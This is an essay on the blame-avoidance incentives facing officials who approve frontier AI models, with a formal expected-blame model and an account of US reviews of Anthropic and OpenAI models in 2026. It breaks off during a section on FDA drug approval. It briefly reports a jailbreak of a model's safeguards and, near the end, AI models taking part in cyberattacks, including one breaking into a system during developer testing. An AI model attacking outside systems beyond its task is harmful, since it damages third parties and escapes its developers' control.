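# Blame-avoidance incentives for officials who would approve frontier AI models

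## Blame, approval errors and the official who must decide

Blame avoidance is acting to escape blame for losses, even if that means worse policy or less credit. Political scientists have studied it mostly in governments that cut pensions and benefits, and in officeholders facing crises and scandals. It also matters for the newer decision of whether to let a company release a powerful AI model.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Under premarket approval, a company may not release a product until a public authority agrees. Most countries require this for new medicines. The approver is the official or body that decides whether the product may be released. US officials did something like this job in 2026, when they reviewed frontier models.

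An official can be blamed for approving a model or for holding it back. If a model she approved helps someone shut down a hospital network, people will ask who signed off on it. If she holds back a model that would have been useful and harmless, its developer will complain, and so may politicians who fear that another country will get ahead. Which kind of blame she fears more will shape how the approval system works in practice, whatever the law requires. That may depend on whether several people share the decision, whether they make it in secret, and whether a default rule applies if they don't decide in time.

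### The decision and its four outcomes

Premarket approval of a frontier model would probably work roughly as follows. The developer finishes training the model and, before release, gives the authority a file on what the model can do, how the company tested it and what safeguards surround it. Government staff or outside evaluators run their own tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The approver then approves the model, refuses it, approves it with conditions (such as release only to vetted customers) or asks for more evidence. A request for more evidence blocks release while it is pending, just as a refusal would, though it is rarely called a refusal.

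An official who approves a general-purpose model has to rely on a forecast, because customers will use the model in ways that no tester tried, and the developer may alter it a month after approval. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to run it), no authority can recall the model afterwards.

Once the approver has chosen, there are four ways for things to turn out.

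| | The model would do more good than harm | The model would do unacceptable harm |
|---|---|---|
| The approver lets it through | Sound approval: people get the benefits, and most of the credit goes to the developer | Wrongful approval: people suffer harm, and a decision on file allowed it |
| The approver refuses or delays | Wrongful refusal: the benefits never arrive, and few people can tell what they missed | Sound refusal: the harm never happens, and the approver has little to show for it |

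An approval is tested when people use the model and see what it does, but a refusal mostly goes untested. A sound refusal and a wrongful one look almost the same from outside, because in both cases the model is not released, the company says it was safe and the official says it wasn't. Critics of drug regulation used this asymmetry to argue that regulators are too cautious.

A mistaken refusal is usually harder to see than a mistaken approval, but with AI a rival's release can expose it. If a rival developer, perhaps in another country, releases a model of about the same ability and no disaster follows, the developer that was refused can point to that release as evidence of what was lost. If disaster does follow, the official who refused looks wise.

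### Losses, gains and negativity bias

The modern study of blame in politics starts with R. Kent Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986). Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains. He called this tendency negativity bias. Suppose a policy takes a hundred dollars from each of a million people and gives a hundred dollars to each of another million. On Weaver's account, the politician loses support overall even though the gains and losses are equal, because the losers resent their loss more than the winners enjoy their gain, and they vote accordingly.

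Even officials who sincerely care about good policy have a reason to put avoiding blame first. Weaver pointed out that officeholders who fail to avoid blame tend to lose their jobs, and then they cannot pursue any policy.

Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, later separated two habits of mind that had been grouped together as negativity bias. Loss aversion, an idea he took from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, means that people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Negativity bias in the narrower sense means that people pay more attention to bad news than to good. This attention bias makes people more likely to hear of a loss, and loss aversion makes them punish the approver more heavily once they do.

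Loss aversion also depends on people's reference point. Someone who has never had a particular AI model doesn't experience its absence as a loss, so they have little reason to blame the approver for refusing it. But if the model is an improved version of one that businesses already rely on, and the approver orders the old one withdrawn as well, she has taken something away from them. National rivalry can also make a delay feel like a loss. People who regard their country as the leader in AI will see a delay as losing that lead, while people in a country that is far behind may hardly notice.

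Weaver was writing about elected politicians, but most approvers would be appointed. Voters cannot remove the head of a testing agency. Her incentives depend on her audience, meaning any group that can punish or reward her: superiors, legislators, the industry, fellow experts and, indirectly, voters. Weaver's argument applies to her only to the extent that these groups share the voters' bias or pass on the voters' anger, for instance when a legislator facing an election calls her to a hearing. An engineer on a technical panel might worry much more about looking foolish to other engineers.

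There are further reasons to be cautious about the theory. The threat of blame changes an official's behavior only if it feels real to them, and a minister with a large majority or a safe post may do unpopular things without much worry. *On credit and blame*, a note in the public policy journal *Policy Sciences*, argues that analysts constantly invoke credit-claiming and blame avoidance without understanding them well. That seems fair, because analysts can easily call any timid decision blame avoidance when the official may simply have thought the product was dangerous.

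### Perceived harm and perceived responsibility

Hood's *The Blame Game* defines blame as perceived avoidable harm combined with perceived responsibility for it. People therefore blame an official only when they think the harm was avoidable and the official was responsible. Nobody can prevent an earthquake, so officials aren't blamed for the earthquake itself, though they may be heavily blamed for the building code. When harm was avoidable but can't be attributed to anyone, people are angry but have no one in particular to blame.

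An officeholder under attack can deny that there is a problem, admit the problem but deny responsibility for it, or admit both. In *Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective*, Hood, Jennings and Copeland tested whether leaders retreat through those positions in that order. They collected 106 responses that four heads of government made to press criticism during personal scandals: Bill Clinton, Tony Blair, the Irish Taoiseach Bertie Ahern and the Canadian prime minister Jean Chrétien. Using negative press coverage as their measure of blame, they found that the leaders tended to respond actively when blame was high and that, to some extent, they did retreat in the expected order. Only the leaders' personal statements had a systematic effect on the next day's coverage.

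Scandals over money and sex differ from decisions on AI models, and a head of government gets more airtime than a regulator. An official deciding on a model can still use the same two defences, denying the problem and denying responsibility, but they don't work equally well for both errors. After a wrongful refusal, she can easily deny the problem, because the benefits are hypothetical and she can say that she saw real risks. After a wrongful approval there may be victims, which makes the problem impossible to deny. She then has to deny responsibility, and in a case involving AI she has many arguments for doing so. She can say that the attacker chose to attack, that the developer wrote the safeguards that failed, and that another company's model might have served the attacker just as well.

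The word "avoidable" in Hood's definition also gives the approver's own staff some power over her. If nobody foresaw the harm, she can say that no reasonable person would have, but she can't say this if an evaluator wrote a memo predicting it. An official who expects to approve therefore has a reason to prefer fewer written warnings, while one who expects to refuse has a reason to collect them.

### Ways to escape the decision

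An approver, or the politicians who design her job, could use several of the strategies Weaver listed for avoiding blame.

The simplest way to avoid blame is to limit the agenda, so that no official has to approve or refuse a model. An agency could define "frontier model" so narrowly that few models qualify, or treat a much more capable version as a minor update to one it has already approved.

Passing the buck means giving the decision to somebody else. Officials who decide whether to release potentially dangerous prisoners on early parole, a job with much the same structure as approving a risky product, often rely on expert commissions to back up their decisions. Weaver cites the US commissions that chose which military bases to close. Each list took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list, so no member had to vote to close the base in his own district. He also reports that commissions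 fail far more often than they succeed. They work best where the parties roughly agree on what to do and want a "collective fig leaf" against angry voters. Parties that disagree on the goal will not hand over the power. A panel on AI approvals might suit a country where most politicians want some dangerous models held back but nobody wants to be the one who does it, though it would do badly where one party thinks any refusal is sabotage.

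An official who can't pass the decision to someone else is left with finding a scapegoat. An official approving AI models could blame, for example, a predecessor who set the testing standard, an outside laboratory that ran the tests or a developer that left information out of its file.

An official can also share the blame with colleagues, which Weaver calls circling the wagons. If the departments responsible for defence, commerce and health all sign an approval, a critic has to attack the whole government or nobody. This works only if everyone takes part. Weaver notes that when party leaders strike a deal in private and agree to defend it together, each must be able to persuade their own followers, and people who value what they give up more than what they get are hard to persuade. If one department revealed that it had doubts, the others would be more exposed to blame than before.

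Officials can also avoid blame by tying their own hands with a rule. Weaver found it striking that politicians give up discretion even when using it would have brought them credit. An agency might announce that any model above a certain score on a test of biological knowledge must wait, and the official can then attribute the delay to the rule. A legislature might instead adopt deemed approval, a default rule under which a missed deadline counts as permission, so that a model can be released without anyone approving it. Weaver describes automatic pension adjustments that several European countries adopted for such reasons, allowing politicians to make cuts with "clean hands". But whoever sets up an automatic rule can usually switch it off. Swedish and German politicians softened their automatic cuts as elections approached. In the United States, President Obama and congressional Republicans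 backed away from the automatic budget cuts due on January 1, 2013. A rule protects an official only while people believe she could not have set it aside, so an approver who can waive the rule will have to explain why she didn't.

These strategies differ in when an official can use them. Hood and colleagues distinguish pre-emptive strategies for limiting responsibility from the reactive management of a crisis. Before anything goes wrong, officials can quietly delegate, write rules and keep items off the agenda. This takes foresight and formal authority, since a junior official may see trouble coming but lack the power to reassign the decision. An official who hides her part in a decision also cannot easily claim credit if it goes well. Reactive blame avoidance is public and hurried. Setting up an expert committee the week after a disaster is unlikely to convince many people, so officials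 must rely mostly on argument and presentation. How many other people an official can plausibly blame by then depends on what she arranged beforehand.

Anticipatory blame avoidance matters more for approval systems because it becomes part of the institution. Hood treats how organisations are designed as a form of blame avoidance, alongside spin. He doesn't think blame avoidance is all bad, since the threat of blame can help clarify who is responsible for what.

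Deflecting blame may not help officials. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, ran survey experiments in which elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because they looked like better leaders. An appointed approver may gain less from looking like a leader. Still, officials could be making sacrifices to avoid blame without improving their standing with the public, and they may continue if they believe it helps.

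### A simple model of the choice

A small calculation illustrates the incentives. The numbers are invented, and the official is a caricature who cares only about blame.

Let p be the chance that the model does serious harm. Traceability is how likely it is that a loss is noticed and linked to the approver's decision. Write tH for the traceability of harm and tL for the traceability of lost benefit. Let BH be the penalty that the official suffers if people blame her for harm, and BL the penalty if they blame her for a lost benefit. Approving then exposes her to an expected penalty of p × tH × BH. Refusing exposes her to (1 − p) × tL × BL, because a benefit is lost only if the model would have been safe. She approves when

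p × tH × BH < (1 − p) × tL × BL.

Say there is a 1% chance that the model causes serious harm (p = 0.01). Harm is easy to trace (tH = 0.9) and ruinous for the official (BH = 100). The lost benefit from refusing a safe model is hard to trace (tL = 0.05), and the penalty for it is mild (BL = 10). Her expected blame is 0.01 × 0.9 × 100 = 0.9 if she approves and 0.99 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.495 if she refuses. She therefore refuses, although the model is 99% likely to be safe.

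Now suppose that the developer has a large public platform and friends in the legislature, and that a foreign rival has just released something similar. People would notice a refusal and know who made it, so tL rises to 0.5. The right side becomes 4.95 and she approves, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

She therefore approves when the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), are below (tL × BL)/(tH × BH). With tL at 0.05, that ratio is about 0.0056, and she refuses any model with more than roughly a 0.55% chance of serious harm. When different people are watching and tL is 0.5, she accepts a risk of up to about 5.3%, almost ten times as high.

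Either decision can go against the public interest, because the official's calculation leaves out the size of the harm to the public (H) and the size of the lost benefit (L). The public gains from approval when p × H is less than (1 − p) × L. If H is 1,000 and L is 20, the expected harm is 10 and the expected lost benefit is 19.8, so the model should be approved, but the official who faces little complaint about refusals wrongly refuses it. If H is 10,000 and nothing else changes, the expected harm is 100 and the model should be refused, but the official who faces loud complaint wrongly approves it. The tenfold increase in harm doesn't change her calculation, because BH was already the loss of her career and can't rise further. This is a serious problem for frontier models in particular, because the worst outcomes that people worry about are far larger than any penalty an official could suffer.

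Her threshold would match the public's only if (tL × BL)/(tH × BH) equaled L/H. I can't think of a reason it would unless someone designed the penalties that way.

The sum gives the official no credit for sound decisions and treats p as known, although she has some choice over how hard to look for danger. It also assumes that all harm appears while she is still in office, but an official who expects to move on in a year has less to fear from damage that appears in three years. It treats all audiences as one, though voters may barely notice a lost benefit while the developer knows exactly what the authority refused and when. A fuller version would estimate the expected penalty from each group separately and add them up. The 0.9 for harm may well be too high for AI, because investigators would first have to establish that an attacker used a particular model, and then that he could not have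 carried out the attack without it.

### Three predictions

Blame avoidance is hard to observe. If an official protects herself well enough in advance, the blame never arrives, and an expert committee that shields her may also exist because she needed expert advice. One way to test for blame avoidance is to compare fields where the risks of blame differ and see whether the decisions, and the institutions that make them, differ in the direction the theory implies. The inequality yields three predictions for such a comparison.

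Officials will be too cautious where harm is easy to trace to them but lost benefits are not. The signs would be long delays, repeated requests for more data, and refusals of products that other countries use without trouble. Officials are also likely to become more cautious after a publicised disaster, and less so when people waiting for a product organise and press for it publicly.

Officials will be too permissive when a stricter decision would deprive a vocal and powerful party of a benefit, and the harm from approval is slow, scattered or easy to blame on someone else. Signs of this would include approvals over the objections of technical staff, conditions that are loosened after a company complains, and agencies that leave much of the checking to the firms they oversee.

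When both kinds of blame are heavy, officials will avoid being seen to decide. In the second example, the official's best choice carries an expected penalty of 0.9. If she can hand the matter to a committee and so cut the traceability of harm from 0.9 to 0.09, her expected penalty for approval falls to 0.09, a larger reduction than she could get from any amount of careful thought about the model. The evidence for this would be unsigned or secret decisions, advisory panels whose advice officials never overrule, deadlines that pass without a decision, and products that reach the market without anyone having approved them.

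## How US officials reviewed frontier models in 2026

In the summer of 2026, US officials forced two powerful AI models off the market, asked a company to hold back a third and finished a framework for reviewing others. No act of Congress gave anyone the job of approving models, and the officials rarely said in public that they had approved or refused anything.

The immediate worry was hacking. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, recounts that in April Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gave its Mythos Preview model to about 50 partners instead of releasing it to everyone, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Commerce Department already had a small testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in May the department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier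 AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first to beat China.

### The June 2 order

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that the government sets through classified tests. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered. It could then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before outside partners received it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

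The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, decides which models are covered. He must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, among others. The departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security had to design the framework in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department.

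No one in this arrangement is responsible for approving or rejecting a model. The NSA director only classifies it, and the order contains no procedure for handling alarming test results. The developer can go ahead when the 30 days run out, because it never needed permission. Another clause bars anyone from reading this part of the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

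The order's one-month review period was a compromise. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, a rejected draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The final version also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of people to consult. The shorter review limits how much blame officials can attract for delay, since a month is much less time than the model took to build. If the model later does harm, officials can point out that the developer took part voluntarily and didn't need their consent.

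An analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, warned that participation might be close to mandatory in practice, because companies that stayed out could face national security scrutiny and damage to their reputation. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic learned that the government also had substantial power outside the voluntary framework.

### The June 12 export controls

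On June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It also released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The company said that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for every customer.

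Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* cites press reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued it, and infers that he probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets Commerce "inform" a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it keeps them confidential. But it had never used one to cut off every foreign national from a previously uncontrolled product.

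The two sides gave different accounts of the evidence. The risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) wrote that Amazon had reportedly given the administration a report on a jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak opened access to Mythos 5, and the White House worried that China could use it. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak of Fable 5, and that the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The company said the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and outsiders couldn't check either account without seeing the report.

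Amazon's report probably made it riskier for officials to do nothing. Government staff had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, so if an attack had followed, officials could have said that they had looked and found no serious danger. That defense would have been hard to make once a large company had warned them. An official worried about blame would then act quickly and explain little, but so would one who believed the report and wanted to keep its details from spreading.

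Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic announced the decision itself (MLex, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*). The trade press treated it as an approval, and *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) credited the White House, although Commerce had imposed the controls. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Fable 5 came back with new guardrails that made it less capable. Cato complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

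### GPT-5.6 and the disputed "green light"

While the controls on Anthropic were still in force, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, which relied on an unnamed source, called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick also discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it.

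Lutnick may have been trying to spread any blame among more people, a strategy Weaver calls "circling the wagons," or he may only have wanted the experts to review the model before its public release.

The public learned of the request from the press and from OpenAI. When the company opened its limited preview on June 26, it wrote that it was doing so at the government's request, and Altman began his announcement with "Bad news". Anthropic had told its customers about the Commerce letter within hours. Both developers told large audiences who was responsible for the delay, which made the lost benefit easier to trace to the government.

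On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". According to Axios' *Scoop* on the decision, CAISI had done further testing, and OpenAI had sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. The official said that any testing or meetings with government experts were voluntary and that the June 2 order barred mandatory preclearance. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

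Both statements can be true. No law provided for White House approval. But officials had asked for a restriction, the company had followed it, and the source was saying that officials no longer objected, which most people would call a green light. Axios did not name the source or the official.

Altman later said that the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and he called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. If those changes came out of the review, officials helped decide what reached the public and would deserve some credit if the changes prevented an attack. But the White House made that credit hard to claim by saying that the decision belonged entirely to the companies. The theory of blame avoidance predicts that officials will give up credit in this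 way to avoid blame.

A company that must go through the process again with its next model also has good reason to praise it in public, so Altman's remarks are weak evidence that the process went well. Another source told Axios, in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, that the export controls on Anthropic might have been avoidable if government and industry had already agreed on how to grade the severity of a jailbreak. Without an agreed scale, each official had to judge which jailbreaks were too severe, and would have had no standard to cite if she turned out to be wrong.

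### The unpublished framework

The framework that Trump ordered in June was meant to supply such standards. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that on August 3 a White House official, again unnamed, said the framework had been complete by the August 1 deadline but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Semafor found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House briefed companies on August 4.

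Three sources then told Axios that the administration had no plans to release the text and that only participating companies would get the details. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that other companies, researchers and US allies therefore did not know what the framework contained. In early September, Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported on a lawsuit against federal agencies over the unreleased framework and on criticism of the secrecy from the advocacy group Protect Democracy. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

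Secret rules make officials' errors harder to trace, because outsiders who don't know the threshold can't show that an official let through a model that exceeded it or held back one that didn't. Secrecy also makes refusals harder to defend, because officials can't attribute them to a rule that nobody outside has seen. It therefore suits officials who expect to let most models through better than those who expect to refuse many.

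### CAISI and its directors

CAISI, which did the testing for the GPT-5.6 review, changed leaders twice within about three months. Collin Burns became director in April and left within days. The Washington Post reported that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. His successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, stepped down after three months. A Commerce spokesperson confirmed Fall's departure, but no reason has been made public. Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent institute, took over as acting director.

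Burns had hardly any time to decide on a model, so the White House can't have punished him for getting one wrong. Fall served during the summer's reviews, but no reason was given for his losing the job, so it would be a guess to blame the reviews. If the report on Burns's removal is right, the next director's standing with the White House will depend partly on which companies she is associated with. She would then have reason to worry about appearing to do Anthropic a favour, even when the evidence supports a decision that helps the company.

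The centre was also short of money and, for part of the year, could not act freely. In the week Anthropic released Fable 5, Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on a directive that restricted the centre's work. Axios put the centre's operating budget at $15 million and cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out the tasks in Trump's AI action plan.

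By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The Associated Press then reported that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026; Head Topics, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*). The centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed. Members of Congress had been asking why since August.

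Critics of the new arrangement told the AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that proximity to the president could bring the testers more prominence and perhaps more money. The arrangement would probably also make it easier for officials to avoid blame. If CAISI publishes a warning and officials allow the model's release anyway, everyone can see what they ignored. They risk much less blame if the warning goes unpublished to a White House office, because the staff who wrote it would have to leak it to prove that they had raised the alarm.

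### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the government's personnel chief help him lead it. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the announcement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

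Clayton, a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, had already described his approach in a television interview on September 30. He opposed a pause in developing advanced models and said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harms from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such laws mostly apply to the companies that make and sell a product, so on Clayton's account a person harmed by a model would seek a remedy from its developer, and the question of whether an official should have stopped the model would rarely come up.

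He has been much more direct about the opposite error. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). An official who works for Clayton could reasonably conclude that he would be angrier if she held back a model unnecessarily than if she let one through too soon.

The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role the federal government should play, so its recommendations should arrive around the start of February 2027. It is also expected to look at how companies report breaches and hacks. By early November the visible results were mostly organisational. On November 5 the Justice Department created a task force to work with Clayton against foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters who might misuse AI, as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something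 called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reported. The White House told the AP that Trump had also asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks.

The companies kept releasing models. In *AI #195*, the newsletter writer Zvi listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Neon among the new models in November. It is unclear whether the government reviewed any of them under the August framework. The framework is secret, so a review could take place without the public hearing about it.

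### The charge of hidden licensing

The administration says that companies cooperated voluntarily in 2026, and that it offered them testing and advice while they decided when to release their models. Officials did ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. One of Axios' sources said they did so because the model had abilities like those of Mythos, not because the administration had suddenly become stricter.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did, because the government was setting standards, choosing who got early access and influencing release dates. The centre sees the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and argues that OpenAI accepted its restriction two weeks later because it had seen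 what could happen. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Its main fear is that officials working under secret rules could play favourites. They could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while letting a rival release its own because the president's family had invested in that rival.

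The Cato Institute, on the other side of American politics, reaches a similar conclusion. It objects to premarket approval of AI in principle, but considers the 2026 reviews worse in some ways than a formal licence because the informal process was "unnecessarily obscure, untraceable, and essentially undisputable". It argues that under a law passed by Congress, an agency would have to give public reasons for restricting a model, and the company could appeal.

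The two think tanks show that the reviews had real force, but they can't show how much, because OpenAI complied and nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the controls on Anthropic, which suggests that fear of the same treatment was not its only motive.

Both think tanks attack the White House for holding too much power over releases and using it in secret. Neither complains that officials let GPT-5.6 or the restored Fable 5 be released too early. This is some evidence that officials were being criticised for too much control rather than too little in the summer of 2026, although these political organisations may not represent the general public. The lack of complaints about early release may also be because neither model had yet caused a disaster.

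### Other explanations for the secrecy

Officials who sign few documents and deny having made a decision may be protecting themselves from blame, but they could have other reasons.

The White House's denial in July follows from the June 2 order. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, so a spokesman who admitted to granting a licence would contradict the president and perhaps invite a lawsuit. Even an official with no fear of blame would therefore have a legal reason to say that no permission was required. But the White House official went further and said that release decisions rest "entirely" with the companies. The law didn't require that claim, and it is hard to reconcile with a request to limit access to government-approved partners. The administration also wrote the bar on licensing, which could itself have been a way to avoid responsibility in advance.

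A lack of statutory power explains much of the informality. Congress had not authorized anyone to approve AI models, so the White House had no law under which it could issue a binding refusal. Just Security argues that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have had no option except private, one-off directives. But Commerce found a legal power on June 12 and used it within three days of a public release. The administration also needed no statute to publish its voluntary framework or to name the official who asked OpenAI to wait.

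The evidence may have been too sensitive to publish. The order provides for classified tests of hacking ability, and a full description of a working jailbreak would help attackers. This would justify withholding the test results and perhaps the exact threshold. It is a weaker reason to hide the whole procedure, including which office a company should contact and how long a review lasts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, attributes the secrecy partly to the administration's own choices. He told the AP that by putting intelligence and defence officials in charge, the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy and executive discretion.

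Industrial policy is harder to distinguish from blame avoidance. An official who believes the United States must stay ahead of China will keep reviews short and lift restrictions soon, and so will one who only fears being blamed for losing the lead. Both motives fit the events. The final order cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, the export controls lasted 18 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited preview. The White House's denial that it had cleared anything is some evidence of blame avoidance, since a government proud of its industrial policy might have boasted of testing and clearing the world's best models. But the White House may instead have thought that the word "cleared" would frighten investors who had been promised there would be no licensing.

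Hostility to Anthropic may explain how officials treated it. On February 27, after a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Secretary moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. On August 27, a federal judge permanently blocked one of the resulting designations, finding that the Defense Department had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. An appeals court upheld a separate designation on September 25. Hostility could also explain Burns's removal, if the report about it is right.

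A comparison from June also suggests hostility towards Anthropic. While Anthropic's models were under export controls, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI system can reproduce known software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* noted that the model had met little political resistance and cited reports that personality clashes had contributed to the action against Anthropic. OpenAI was working with cybersecurity companies and researchers, so its model may have carried less risk than one open to the public. That could explain why officials treated it differently from Fable 5, but not from Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also limited to a small group of defenders. A reported jailbreak may be another difference, since Amazon's warning was about Anthropic's models, not OpenAI's.

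Hostility between the administration and Anthropic could explain why Anthropic received a legal order while OpenAI received a request to hold back GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration, so hostility can't explain the request itself.

Blame avoidance is therefore only one of several reasons officials reviewed models as they did. They worked informally largely because they had no statute, and their dispute with Anthropic probably made them harsher towards the company. Blame avoidance does most to explain the secrecy of the entire framework and the claim that companies alone decide, since neither the law nor the need to protect sensitive evidence required those choices.

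### Who faced scrutiny after the hacking incidents

In 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which their models had taken part in cyberattacks on outside systems. If the government's reviews had made officials answerable for models, these incidents should have led someone to ask which officials had reviewed the models involved and what they had concluded.

Attention went mainly to the developers. In September, Trump asked leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but the administration did not say how it would check that they did. Clayton's answer to AI harms relied on liability law. After the November midterms, the technology site Engadget predicted that the new Democratic majorities in Congress would investigate what the companies had been doing.

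The government also faced demands, all of them about what it was hiding. Several senators had written to the administration for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress, and members of Congress wanted to know why CAISI had stopped publishing. The lawsuit over the framework was against federal agencies. None of these accused a particular official of letting through a model that later did harm.

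It would have been difficult to hold a particular official responsible for letting a model through. For GPT-5.6, the public record contains an anonymous report of a green light and an anonymous denial. A legislator looking for the responsible official would not know whether to call the National Cyber Director, Lutnick, the head of CAISI or the White House chief of staff. This low traceability makes letting a model through much safer for officials than holding one back. Developers were quick to tell the public who had delayed their models, but they had no similar reason to say which official had been content to see a model released.

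The incidents are still a weak test of whether the way officials made decisions protected them from blame. If a model broke into a system during its developer's own testing, before any release, no reviewer had cleared it, so investigators had no approval to examine. The incidents also raised the question of whether a company can control its own systems, while the government's tests were designed to measure how well a model can hack. It would be a stronger test if GPT-5.6, or another model that CAISI had tested before its release, contributed to a serious attack. Investigators could then find the test results and meeting records, but the officials who attended could answer that the White House had said at the time that it was not granting permission.

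## Drug approval at the US Food and Drug Administration

In 2026, the White House denied that it had cleared any AI model. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can't deny clearing a new drug that is on sale, because US law forbids companies to sell one until the agency approves it. Critics have argued for half a century that fear of blame makes FDA officials too cautious. Some of their evidence is good, but patients, companies and politicians have also punished the FDA for delay.

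### Thalidomide

In September 1960 an American company applied to market thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe since 1957. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor who had joined the FDA a month earlier. She later guessed that her colleagues gave it to a newcomer because they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch*. Kelsey found that many of the reports on patients were closer to testimonials than to science, and she sent the application back. The company wrote letters and telephoned as often as three times a week, and she told Life magazine that most of the things they called her were unprintable.

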